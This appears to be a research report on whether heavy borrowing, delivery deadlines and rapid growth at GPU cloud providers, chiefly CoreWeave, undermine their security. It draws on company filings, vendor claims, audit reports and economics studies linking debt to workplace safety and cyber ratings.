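CoreWeave's security chief set out the company's approach in a 2026 article on its website. The security chief argues that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that attackers can exploit a new one within hours, so taking thirty days to patch it is too slow, and proposes a new four-part standard for AI clouds. CoreWeave has a commercial interest in this argument. The article ends with an invitation to talk to the company's experts, and its recommended questions for any provider begin with hardware isolation, one of CoreWeave's selling points.

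The first item is automated enforcement, which should promptly restore a server's approved settings if they drift, even overnight, without waiting for staff. Records of how often and how quickly this happens would be good evidence against the claim that growth overwhelms the security staff, because the work would no longer depend on someone finding time for it. The records would not show that the approved settings were right, and automation can copy a mistake to every server. The article also advises buyers to ask how long a provider takes to patch a newly disclosed flaw, but gives no figure for CoreWeave.

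CoreWeave also promises continuous visibility, with logs and configuration data sent directly to the customer's own security tools. A customer can test this in an afternoon. If it works, CoreWeave will find it harder to hide neglect on that customer's machines. But the customer sees only what CoreWeave forwards, which need not include data from the management network or other customers' servers.

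The strongest technical claim is about isolation. CoreWeave keeps customers apart with dedicated processors, Nvidia's BlueField-3 cards. These are small computers inside a server, separate from the part the customer controls, so a mistake in the customer's software should leave the boundary intact. Patel and colleagues independently support part of this claim, counting CoreWeave among the few advanced operators that use such cards to separate customers. But the security chief goes further and writes that a misconfiguration "cannot weaken" the boundary.

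That is too strong, because the card's security depends on its settings. By default it trusts the server's administrator, who in a bare-metal cloud is often the customer, as Nanos and colleagues explain. A customer could reach the card's processor and install software there that would survive the provider wiping the server's disks. To prevent this, the operator has to switch the card to a stricter mode. The testers found this access open on at least one machine but did not name the provider. CoreWeave may well use the stricter mode everywhere, but a customer would have to check.

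CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) states that every server has one of these cards, but CoreWeave promises the separation only "on supported Nodes" in its documentation, so a customer would also want to know which machines the claim covers. An InfiniBand network still needs its own keys, whatever the cards do for Ethernet.

CoreWeave also offers evidence from outsiders, including a SOC 2 Type II report and results from independent penetration tests. According to Nebius' *SOC 2*, an accredited firm prepares a Type II report by examining how a company designed its controls and whether they worked over a set period. Such a report would show that the company followed its security processes for some months, but not that every network key was correct. Nanos and colleagues call such reports the "absolute lowest bar". CoreWeave also cites "alignment" with the ISO 27001 standard, which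 is a weaker claim than certification.

Even if all four claims are true, they show that CoreWeave has good security but not whether growth paid for it. Determining that would require comparing the company's security spending and staffing each year with its number of clusters.

### What other providers say

Rival providers describe their security in very similar language. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* describes its security controls as "built-in, not bolted on", and Shayestehmehr (2026) writes in *Security you can trust* that security at Crusoe "isn't bolted on as an afterthought". Nobody outside the companies could test either claim.

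The certificates are more informative, but they do little to distinguish one provider from another. CoreWeave and Lambda both report SOC 2 Type II audits, and Nebius lists one and an ISO 27001 certificate. Crusoe earned an ISO 27001 certificate in early 2026, and by September SemiAnalysis had lowered its rating of Crusoe from Gold to Bronze. The rating also covers price, reliability and support, and SemiAnalysis had raised its standards since the earlier rating, so the drop does not prove that Crusoe's security was poor, but it does show that a certificate reveals little about a provider's overall quality.

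Each of Lambda's largest clusters serves a single customer and shares no components with other customers "from the perimeter firewall down", according to Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025), a claim that a tester could check. The customer can also revoke Lambda's access. If this is accurate, a wrong partition key inside such a cluster could not expose another customer, so a large contract would have paid for better isolation. Smaller customers on Lambda's shared services would not benefit.

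A company can buy some protection faster than it can build it, though its staff still have to act on the alerts. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells a ready-made threat detection platform, announced that Nebius agreed in March 2026 to add the platform to its cloud.

### Whether the money reaches security

A growing provider may not be able to spend the capital it raises on security staff, since lenders typically tie their loans to chip purchases. Shareholders' money usually comes with fewer restrictions. The argument that growth pays for security is therefore stronger for a provider that sells shares than for one that relies on loans, and strongest for one whose contracts already bring in cash. Even then, a new security team needs months to become useful, and the new clusters may open sooner.

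Good security could also bring growth, since large customers may choose providers that are already secure. CoreWeave replaced its insecure product by about 2023, before most of the twentyfold rise in its revenue. The big contracts of the following years cannot have paid for that replacement, though earlier investors may have. Anyone who simply compared large and small providers would wrongly credit growth for security that came first.

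The next table sets out what one would expect to find under each explanation if it were the main one.

| Situation | Debt and deadlines crowd out security | Inexperience is the cause | Growth pays for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded novice with loose deadlines | Few faults | Many faults, including basic design errors | Faults decline as the money pays for a team |
| Experienced provider with heavy debt and tight deadlines | Known work stays unfinished | Few faults, mostly in upkeep | Few faults if its contracts bring in enough cash |
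| Year after a large new contract | More postponed repairs | More faults only where new staff run the clusters | More security staff and automation per cluster |
| Tester reports a cheap fault | Repair waits until after the next handover | Quick repair once staff understand it | Quick repair on every cluster |
| Internal records from before the report | Requests that managers deferred | No sign that anyone knew | Security budget rising with revenue |

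## How tight money, deadlines and staffing are at GPU clouds

CoreWeave is the easiest GPU cloud to examine for financing pressure because it has borrowed heavily and publishes accounts every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), which takes its figures from the company's results release. Its operating income of $207 million did not cover its net interest expense of $846 million. Its backlog was about $132.5 billion, roughly twice the figure at the end of 2025.

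The $207 million is CoreWeave's profit before interest and taxes under standard US accounting rules. It is what remains of revenue after all operating costs, including depreciation, the value that chips and other equipment lose as they age. Depreciation uses no cash, so the $207 million is a poor measure of the money available for lenders or staff. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that operations brought in $1.975 billion of cash in the same quarter. CoreWeave also publishes an adjusted operating income of $379 million, which excludes the cost of share-based pay. Both profit figures are far below the interest bill.

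CoreWeave's interest expense grew quickly during 2026, but its revenue kept up. The first-quarter figures in the table come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The second-quarter revenue, interest and loss come from Fortune (2026). Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on equipment.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Net interest | Interest as share of revenue | Net loss | Free cash flow |
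|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.08bn | $536m | 26% | $740m | −$4.7bn |
| Second | $2.58bn | $640m | 25% | $626m | −$5.7bn |
| Third | $3.66bn | $846m | 23% | $709m | −$7.5bn |

Interest took 23% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 as well. CoreWeave's forecasts imply a similar share for the fourth quarter of 2026, with interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion on revenue of roughly $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion. Interest is a heavy burden on CoreWeave, but it has not been growing faster than revenue. If interest alone determined how much the company could spend on security, the security budget could have grown as fast as revenue.

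Even a large security team would cost little compared with interest, which came to about $9.2 million a day in the third quarter. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for a security engineer, one day's interest would pay thirty engineers for a year.

### Where the cash goes

In the first quarter, CoreWeave's revenue minus running costs, excluding depreciation and share-based pay, was nearly $1.2 billion. It paid $364 million in interest and repaid $1.3 billion of debt, about $1.7 billion in total. That gives a rough debt-service coverage ratio of about 0.7 for the whole company, which means the ordinary business did not bring in enough to cover these payments. This did not breach any covenant, because covenants apply to particular loans. Some of the repayments may also have been refinancing that CoreWeave chose to do.

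Yet CoreWeave reported $3.0 billion of cash from operations that quarter, after interest. Most of it came from the timing of payments. Customers paid about $1.0 billion of outstanding bills, CoreWeave's own unpaid bills and accrued expenses grew by almost as much, and customers paid nearly $0.6 billion in advance. Timing can also work against the company. In the third quarter, customers' unpaid bills rose by $1.7 billion, and without $2.1 billion of new advance payments, operations would have used more cash than they brought in.

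After repaying debt in the first quarter, CoreWeave would have had about $1.6 billion left, but it then spent $7.7 billion on equipment, mostly using new loans and shares. Cash was short because the company was expanding. If it had stopped buying chips that quarter, it could have paid its lenders and any plausible security team, but it would have broken promises to customers waiting for new clusters.

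CoreWeave borrows to buy the equipment it needs to grow. The amount it owed rose from $24.9 billion at the end of March to $46.9 billion at the end of September. Some of the interest on the new loans will come due before the equipment they paid for earns anything.

### Cheap loans and expensive bonds

In its first-quarter filing, CoreWeave wrote that it expected its cost of capital to keep declining. By November, some of its bonds yielded more than 16% and its shares had fallen by over 40% in about a month (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). CoreWeave's interest on existing bonds did not go up, because a yield is what an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price. Its debt cost 7.9% on average, but new bonds would have been far more expensive. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal told analysts that at those yields the parent company did not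 intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

Unsecured debt isn't backed by particular chips or a particular contract. It is potentially more useful to a security team than secured debt, because the company can usually spend it on salaries, audits or software as well as chips. So the bond market cut off some of the money that could most easily have paid for security.

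How much this matters depends on what other money the company could use. CoreWeave had raised about $4.2 billion during the quarter in convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. It had also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. It expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, more than $3 billion of it for infrastructure already running. Some of that money should be available for general use.

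In the illustrative security model used earlier, a limit on borrowing affected security spending far more than the interest rate did. Raising the rate from 9% to 16% would lower spending only from $8.5 million to $8.1 million. CoreWeave has voluntarily limited its borrowing in part by deciding to stop issuing unsecured bonds.

Loans that depend on a particular customer contract remained much cheaper. Dina reports that CoreWeave was planning one with an investment-grade rating and a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its riskier bonds paid. An earlier loan of this kind, for $8.5 billion, closed in March 2026 on cheaper terms than the $2.6 billion August loan, which runs longer than the customer contracts behind it.

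The August loan also sets a minimum coverage ratio of 1.35. The hypothetical cluster in the first section had a ratio of 1.25, so it would have breached the covenant even if it had opened on time. If the same cluster still had $30 million a quarter left after running costs but owed only $20 million in debt payments, its ratio would be 1.5. If lenders tested that one quarter alone, the cluster could then open about eight days late before its ratio fell below 1.35, or almost three weeks late if the minimum were 1.10. A covenant that covers a full year, or that starts only after the customer has moved in, would allow more time.

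A provider can therefore be under strong financial pressure on one cluster and very little on another. Comparing the two could help show whether debt affects security, because the same company builds both with the same engineers and security chief. If security work were later or less complete on the clusters with the tightest loans, inexperience would be a poor explanation. The clusters would also need similar customers and deadlines, since the customers lenders prefer may also have the strictest security requirements.

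Still, the clusters are not financially separate. CoreWeave holds GPUs and contracts in separate companies, but Global Data Center Hub reports that $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt is recourse debt, meaning lenders can make a claim on the parent company if the original source of repayment falls short. A failure on one large contract could therefore reduce the money available for central functions that every cluster needs, including the security team.

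### From lenders to customers

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would cover most of the company's capital needs for 2027, according to Wheatley. A prepayment normally carries no interest, but CoreWeave still has to deliver the service. The company is replacing some borrowing with prepayments, which could lower its interest costs but tighten its deadlines.

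CoreWeave still has a lot of capacity to deliver. At the end of September it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of electrical power but was using only about 1.7 gigawatts. It added around 280 megawatts a quarter in 2026, and at that pace, bringing the rest into use would take about two and a half years. According to CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), its active power had already grown from just over 10 megawatts in 2022 to more than 360 in 2024 and more than 1,500 by the middle of 2026, across 51 data centers.

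Some of the hurry is CoreWeave's choice. In November it raised the lower end of its 2026 investment forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it now planned to install equipment and hand it to customers earlier. It did not raise its forecast for the amount of power in use at the end of the year. If buildings and electricity remain the bottleneck, engineers could do the security work that doesn't need a finished cluster while they wait.

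### Defaults and missed dates

In 2024, CoreWeave committed several technical defaults on a $7.6 billion loan led by the investment firm Blackstone, meaning it broke the loan's terms in ways other than failing to pay. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the breaches involved using money for expansion in Europe, which the loan did not allow. The lenders waived the defaults and amended the terms.

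This episode is weak evidence of a cash shortage. A company struggling to make its payments would normally ask for more time, whereas CoreWeave had apparently moved money somewhere its loan agreement did not allow. That looks more like aggressive expansion, poor tracking of the agreement's terms, or both. The lenders had the right to act against a fast-growing borrower but chose to accommodate it, so a covenant may worry a provider's managers less than its wording suggests.

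The Financial Times also reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its business with CoreWeave over delivery problems and missed deadlines. CoreWeave disputed this and said no customer had canceled a contract or walked away from its commitments. Both accounts may be true if Microsoft declined capacity it had discussed but not contracted for. Microsoft remained CoreWeave's largest customer by far.

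A delay later in 2025 is better documented. In November, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion and blamed a data center developer that had fallen behind. It also cut its forecast for 2025 investment to $12–14 billion, from $20–23 billion a quarter earlier, Fortune (2025) reported. The affected customer accepted a later schedule, so CoreWeave kept the contract but had to wait for the revenue.

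In that case the deadline turned out to be negotiable. The customer had few alternatives, because other providers were also short of finished buildings, and CoreWeave could present the cause as outside its control. A provider that asked for two more weeks to finish its own security work would have a weaker excuse. It would have to make the awkward admission that the cluster was running but not yet safe, although a sensible customer would rather wait than use an unsafe cluster.

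Construction delays also affect security work differently from installation delays. If a building is three months late, nobody can finish configuring servers there, but the security team has three more months for its other work. Security could suffer if managers then shorten the final tests to make up for lost time. CoreWeave's accounts do not show whether this happened in 2025.

### What customers can do about a late cluster

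Microsoft has similar contracts with Nebius and IREN. When IREN signed its contract, it disclosed that Microsoft could terminate the deal if IREN missed certain delivery dates.

The Nebius terms described earlier are more lenient on paper, because they give Nebius a grace period and let it offer other capacity instead. The grace period is more dependable, since Nebius is unlikely to have suitable machines available in a market with no spare GPUs. If the building was ready on time and the grace period is longer than ten days, a provider could take ten more days to separate its management network without risking the contract.

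IREN has less room for error in one respect, because Microsoft's prepayment covers only about a third of IREN's order with Dell, and IREN would owe the rest even if Microsoft canceled. IREN handed over its first deployment about five months after the first chips were due to arrive, much slower than the two weeks CoreWeave once advertised. Part of the difference is probably that CoreWeave's figure was for a finished building, while IREN was still constructing its site.

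Customers' right to cancel is also less of a threat to providers when prices are rising. CoreWeave's management said that prices rose by about 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. A customer that signed at 2025 prices would have to pay more to replace the capacity, so it has a strong reason to wait for a late cluster. A provider that lost the contract might also be able to rent the same chips to someone else at a higher price, if its lenders accepted the new customer. If prices fell, customers might use a missed date to get out of an expensive contract, and the provider might have to rent the chips out for less.

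Rising prices also increase the cost of leaving machines idle. A 25% rise followed by a 10% rise adds nearly 38% to the rent lost on each day of extra security work, at least for chips that the provider has not already promised at a fixed price. So in late 2026 providers had more reason to open quickly, even though they had less reason to fear cancellation. But with so many customers waiting, they could also insist on finishing the security work first without much risk of losing the sale.

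CoreWeave depends less on a single customer than it did a year ago. Its two largest customers supplied about 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while the largest alone supplied 72% a year earlier. In March 2026, Meta committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $21 billion for capacity through 2032. Having several large customers makes losing one less dangerous for the company, but its engineers have to meet deadlines for more customers.

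### Weak controls over the accounts

In discussing business risks in its first-quarter filing, CoreWeave writes that rapid growth places "a significant strain" on its management, engineering and other resources. It warns that customers may also press it to meet tight schedules, and that it might then have to devote a large share of its resources to its most important customers, at the expense of "other important development projects."

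The company's own warning is close to the mechanism critics describe. But a listed company includes such warnings to tell investors what could go wrong, and its lawyers have good reason to list every possibility. The warning does not mention security work among the projects that might suffer, and it is not evidence that any project did suffer.

Before its share listing in March 2025, CoreWeave reported several material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that it might fail to prevent or catch an important error in its accounts. They included too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations, and poor separation of duties, so one employee could carry out steps that should have needed two. CoreWeave had also not properly designed and maintained general IT controls over the software used for its accounts, such as controls on who could use or change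 it. It said the weaknesses arose because it lacked the necessary processes, systems and staff.

CoreWeave's weaknesses in financial controls were still open in early 2026. Its filing for the quarter that ended in March listed the company's ability to fix them among the uncertainties investors should consider. Such weaknesses can stay open while a company works on them, because a new control normally has to work for some time before the company can declare the weakness fixed, and a fast-growing business keeps adding new transactions for the control to cover. The annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should be the first in which an outside auditor has to give an opinion on these controls.

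None of this is a breach or proof that CoreWeave's cybersecurity is weak. A company can have a poorly controlled accounting system and well-protected clusters, because different people usually run them. The IT part comes closest to cybersecurity. If too many employees could change the accounting software, someone was careless about access, and the same might be true of the management network. But the accounts don't show whether it is, and SemiAnalysis, which tested the clusters, gives CoreWeave its top rating.

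The weaknesses are better evidence of how growth affects a company's internal work. CoreWeave blamed missing people, processes and systems, as one would expect if the business had outgrown its staff. It did not blame a shortage of money. In the year after the listing it raised billions of dollars, far more than it needed to hire accountants, but the weaknesses remained, so money evidently could not fix them quickly. If security at a GPU cloud has a similar problem, starting the work earlier or growing more slowly would help more than cheaper loans.

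Slow repair of financial controls is only limited evidence of how a company handles security. Investors and regulators see the accounts, and auditors check them, so managers are under pressure to fix financial controls. Few outsiders can check a partition key or a management network. A company that takes more than a year to fix a financial weakness it had to disclose could take even longer to fix a security weakness it did not have to disclose. It could also be faster, if its engineers care more about their clusters than its executives care about accounting procedures.

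### Staff and security spending

CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus. To keep the same number of employees per megawatt of power, it would have needed about 2,100 a year later and almost 3,700 by the middle of 2026. A lower headcount would not be alarming if automation made up the difference. The total also includes salespeople and accountants, so it does not show how many employees worked on security.

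CoreWeave spent $69 million on sales and marketing in the first quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Some of the increase may have come from acquisitions, but a company that badly needed to save cash would be unlikely to let this budget grow so fast. If CoreWeave underfunded its security team during the same period, the reason was probably its priorities rather than a lack of money.

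General and administrative costs, which cover functions such as management, finance and law, fell from $175 million to $164 million, although revenue more than doubled. The drop is not good evidence of the cuts that critics expect, because the earlier quarter included a large one-time charge for employees' shares when the company went public. Without that charge, these costs would probably have risen.

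CoreWeave's largest expense, technology and infrastructure, grew from $561 million to $1.27 billion. It may include security engineers' pay, but it also includes much of the depreciation on a rapidly growing stock of equipment. CoreWeave could therefore have doubled or halved its security team without visibly changing the total.

CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN do not disclose how much they spend on security. US rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work, but not to publish their security budget or the size of their security team. Private providers do not have to disclose any of this.

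Hiring is a little more visible. CoreWeave's appointment of a security chief and the job advertisements at Lambda and Crusoe, mentioned earlier, suggest that these companies were willing to spend money on security while expanding. But an advertisement does not show how long the post had been empty, whether anyone took it, or whether the new engineer first worked on fixing old clusters or opening new ones.

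CoreWeave's bond yields jumped in the autumn of 2026, after most of the hiring and spending described here and after SemiAnalysis published its latest ratings in September. It is therefore not yet clear whether a security budget maintained while borrowing was cheap and share prices were rising would last through a year without those conditions.

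## What studies of indebted firms show about safety and cybersecurity

GPU clouds do not publish their security budgets, so researchers cannot directly check whether the more indebted ones spend less. But economists have studied a similar question about workplace safety. A company pays for safety now and benefits slowly, by having fewer accidents, and serious accidents are rare enough that the benefit is hard to prove. A manager can also cut training or maintenance for a year without investors noticing.

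### Injuries, debt and sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. Their main test compared injury rates at the same workplace over time as its parent company's debt rose or fell. When the parent's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), the injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate, or about one extra injury a year for every 430 workers. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

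Injury rates tracked firms' debt in the previous two years but not their later debt, which is evidence against the idea that the cost of injuries pushes firms into debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. One rival explanation they list, which is also central to the dispute over GPU clouds, is that fast growth may use up a firm's cash and also lead to more injuries, because its workers are new or overloaded. They controlled for investment and for hours worked per employee, but not for workers' experience.

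They then looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons largely unrelated to safety. For each event, they matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared the changes in their injury rates.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those of firms with foreign profits | −8.7% | Not significant in one of two models when the matched workplaces are in the same industry |
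| 2008 credit crisis | Those of firms with a lot of debt due within a year | +11.9% | Injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis |
| Rising oil prices, 2002–2009 | Non-oil sites of oil producers | −8.4% | Only 150 sites, belonging to 19 firms |

The percentages are scaled to a very large change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a firm's assets. The tax holiday supplied closer to 4% of assets, and the injury rate fell by about 2.4%. Injury rates responded more strongly to the tax holiday and to oil prices at firms with more debt.

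The three events affected different firms, so one hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The tax holiday also avoids much of the problem with growth, since a firm could bring home its foreign profits whether or not it was expanding. In November 2026, high yields led CoreWeave to rule out new unsecured bonds. Its position then most resembles the 2008 case, which is the weakest of the three tests.

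*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls. Firms with more debt, or closer to default, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The researchers used two sudden drops in cash flow that hit whole industries, and also found more recalls at firms with more debt due when the financial crisis began. Faulty products resemble cloud breaches more than factory injuries do, because the buyer suffers the harm and usually can't inspect the product beforehand. But a firm can recall a product only after someone finds the defect, so careful testing can also lead to more recalls.

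### Pressure from lenders, analysts and tax bills

A loan may do the most harm after the borrower breaks its terms. Lenders can then threaten to demand early repayment, and they often use that power to get higher interest or spending cuts by the borrower.

*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 US firms from 2000 to 2017. The firms' loans required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing firms just below the minimum with firms just above it. The two groups should be much alike, except that lenders have gained power over the firms below the minimum.

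In the year after a firm broke a covenant, US safety regulators recorded 22% more violations at its workplaces, or 25% more when the researchers included only firms within 20% of the minimum. They also report an 83% rise in penalties, but that figure deserves less weight. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the penalty, and the coefficient of 0.144 would ordinarily mean a rise of about 15%. Any percentage from this regression is unreliable because firms averaged only 0.31 safety violations a year, so at least two thirds of the observations must have had no penalty.

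Regulators' records also depend on complaints, which bring inspectors. If a firm lays off staff to satisfy its lenders, the remaining workers may report more hazards. Chatterjee and colleagues partly answer this objection with separate injury records from high-hazard workplaces, where injuries also rose after covenant violations.

The increase was statistically significant at firms with high debt or no credit rating, but not at firms with low debt or a rating, though the estimate for rated firms was still about two thirds of the estimate for unrated ones. The increase was also not significant where unions were strongest, which makes sense because workers see hazards every day and a union can protest on their behalf. A GPU cloud's customers, by contrast, would have to run tests to discover a missing network key.

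Lenders might also relieve some of the pressure on engineers. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) found in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* that firms invested less, made fewer acquisitions and sharply reduced their debt after breaking a covenant. At a GPU cloud, less investment would mean fewer new clusters and fewer deadlines, so engineers might have time to finish old work.

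*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2019) used census data to show that indebted firms made cuts to side businesses and less productive sites. Those cuts are a reasonable way to save money, but managers under pressure might also consider a team that looks for security flaws dispensable, because it earns no revenue. These studies mostly cover firms whose finances had weakened, so they apply poorly to CoreWeave's 2024 defaults, which were over where it spent loan money.

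Shareholders can put pressure on managers even when a firm has no debt. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at firms whose profits met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) interprets this as managers cutting spending that outsiders can't easily track. CoreWeave makes losses, so its investors may pay more attention to revenue and new capacity than to profit. Its managers might similarly be tempted to open a cluster just before a quarter ends so that it counts toward meeting the forecast.

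*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* also covers 33 changes in US state profit taxes between 2002 and 2011. After a tax rise, injury rates went up by 6% compared with workplaces in states that did not change their taxes, and by 9.4% compared with those in counties just across the state border. The effect was greater at firms that barely met their forecasts. The overall increase in injuries seems too large for the money involved, since the average tax rise was only 0.8 percentage points, or $80,000 on a profit of $10 million.

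Injuries did not fall after tax cuts, but they did fall after the tax holiday that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, so it remains unclear whether firms restore protection when they have more money. If they don't, a GPU cloud that skips security work when money is short may still not do it after its next share sale.

### Why some indebted firms are safer

Golbe and Filer reached the opposite conclusion about debt in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*. They examined 5,492 safety inspections at 793 US plants in thirteen industries between 1972 and 1987. Firms with more debt generally had better safety records, although debt made less difference at more profitable firms. More profitable firms also had better records, as one would expect if a shortage of cash harmed safety.

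Golbe and Filer discuss several possible reasons. Debt can discipline managers because waste may lead to bankruptcy. Shareholders who would lose money in a bankruptcy also want to avoid costly accidents. An indebted firm may also prefer buying equipment, which lenders can check and use as collateral, to training workers or slowing the pace of work. It would then pass more inspections without necessarily being safer. A GPU cloud provider could similarly pay for an audit certificate that lenders and customers ask about, while neglecting a management network that neither will look at.

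Cohn and Wardlaw make a related criticism of a later version of the study, arguing that spending cuts can cause injuries without causing violations. They also object that the sample was small and that the analysis did not compare each plant with itself over time. But Chatterjee and colleagues also counted violations and found more of them when lenders gained power, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Perhaps moderate debt makes managers careful, while a lender who can call in the loan makes them cut whatever they can. However, Cohn and Wardlaw found harm from ordinary debt as well.

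Private-equity buyouts provide some evidence against the idea that debt harms safety. The buyer usually pays partly with loans that the purchased company must repay, so the company's debt jumps. Yet *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found a significant improvement in injury rates after buyouts. They argue that leaving the stock market frees a firm from short-term pressure and lets it concentrate on running its operations well.

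New owners may also replace the managers, or choose badly run firms that have the most room to improve. The buyout result therefore shows that a company can become safer while carrying much more debt, but not that the debt itself helped. Unlike firms taken private in a buyout, CoreWeave listed its shares in 2025, which gave it quarterly forecasts to meet on top of its loans.

Older studies of single industries are just as divided. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research that found more serious accidents at less profitable airlines. Golbe and Filer cite one study that found little relationship between airline profits and safety, and another that found that financial strength had no effect on safety at nuclear power plants.

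### Security ratings, debt and profit

The most direct test of debt and cybersecurity is *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (2026), by Doś, Flori and colleagues, which used 2022 data on 1,211 firms in the United States, Europe and China. It measured cybersecurity with ratings from Bitsight, a company that scores firms from the outside by looking for badly configured servers, signs of malware and publicly disclosed breaches. The study compared firms with Bitsight's "advanced" grade, a score of at least 740 out of 900, with firms in the grade below. It left out the lowest grade because very few firms were in it.

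Firms with more debt relative to equity were less likely to be rated advanced. On the reported coefficients, raising debt from 57% of equity (the median) to 122% (the upper quartile) lowers the odds of an advanced rating by a little under a quarter. For a firm with the sample's average chance of 44%, that would reduce the chance to about 38%.

However, firms with a higher return on equity (profit divided by the owners' money in the business) also had worse ratings. If debt harmed security mainly by using up cash, more profitable firms should have had better ratings.

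Doś and colleagues propose a separate reason for each result. Managers of profitable firms may grow overconfident or face less scrutiny from shareholders. Debt may weaken security even when cash is plentiful, because owners pay for protection while lenders receive much of the benefit through a lower risk of default. Economists call this debt overhang. In terms of the Gordon and Loeb model, debt overhang reduces the loss that owners take into account, whereas a cash shortage raises the price of protection.

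The profit result may simply reflect the kinds of firms in the sample. A quarter of the firms had returns on equity below −36%, and 38% of the sample were healthcare firms. Many of the loss-makers could be small drug developers with few internet-facing systems for Bitsight to mark down. The regression controls for industry and number of employees but may not fully capture such differences.

Bitsight's method is also a poor fit for GPU clouds. An outside scan can't show whether a provider isolates its customers from one another or has changed the passwords on its management controllers. If indebted firms maintain what outsiders can check and cut the rest, their ratings will be too high. The researchers also had only one year of data, so they could not test whether the debt came before the weak security.

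### Who suffers attacks

Records of actual attacks show a different pattern. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examines 307 attacks on 224 US firms from 2005 to 2017. In each attack, an outsider broke in and personal information was lost. The paper uses four statistical models to estimate which firms were likely to be attacked.

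Kamiya and colleagues used four statistical models to study which firms suffer cyberattacks. In all four, firms that had difficulty raising money were less likely to be attacked. Firms with more debt also had fewer attacks in every model, but the relationship was statistically significant in only one. Firms with faster sales growth had fewer attacks too, and that relationship was significant in three of the four models.

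CFO Dive reports that in an American Enterprise Institute study of attacks between 1999 and early 2022, high profits and large cash holdings made a future attack more likely. These results do not support the claim that debt or growth leads to breaches, but they are weak evidence against it, because attackers choose their targets and a struggling firm may have little worth stealing. Companies under closer scrutiny from investors were also more likely to report attacks, so some firms may appear in the records mainly because they were more open.

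A GPU cloud that is short of cash can still be an attractive target because its machines hold its customers' models and data. Records of breaches involving personal information are also a narrow measure for this industry, since they might not include the theft of an AI model from a provider's servers.

UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* describes a study of 1,014 US data breaches, in which firms that spent more on equipment and research were more likely to suffer repeat breaches. GPU clouds also spend heavily on equipment, but the article attributes the pattern partly to the visibility and complex systems of large companies, so it doesn't show that investment took resources away from security.

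Kamiya and colleagues also found fewer attacks at firms whose boards had a risk committee. A committee costs very little, so this may mean that the board's attention matters more than money. Careful firms may also be more likely to set up committees.

Attacks can cause financial trouble as well as result from it. Binfarè (2020), in *The Real Effects of Operational Risk*, found that after a breach, lenders tightened firms' covenants and raised the spread they charged over the benchmark interest rate by 15 to 20%. The American Accounting Association's *Do Banks Price Firms' Data Breaches?* describes similar results, including more demands for collateral. In an earlier version of their study, Kamiya and colleagues found that debt rose after attacks in which personal financial information was stolen. A researcher who finds heavy debt and past breaches at the same firms therefore has to establish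 which came first.

### Gaps in the cybersecurity research

In *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches*, Liu and Babar reviewed 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines on the causes of cyber risk and the effects of attacks. Little of this research seems to treat a company's finances as a cause. According to Doś and colleagues, researchers have rarely examined whether any company characteristic other than size affects cyber risk. Economists have studied whether injuries become more common after a covenant violation or a buyout, but apparently no one has published a similar study of data breaches.

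The closest research on pressure to meet profit forecasts concerns privacy rather than security. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Chang, who found that firms that barely beat their annual earnings target had about 20% more trackers on their websites than similar businesses. Trackers follow visitors around the web and help firms aim their advertising. The firms seem to have made money by reducing their users' privacy in a way few users would notice. The comparison with security is loose, because adding trackers brings in revenue, whereas skipping security work only saves money or time.

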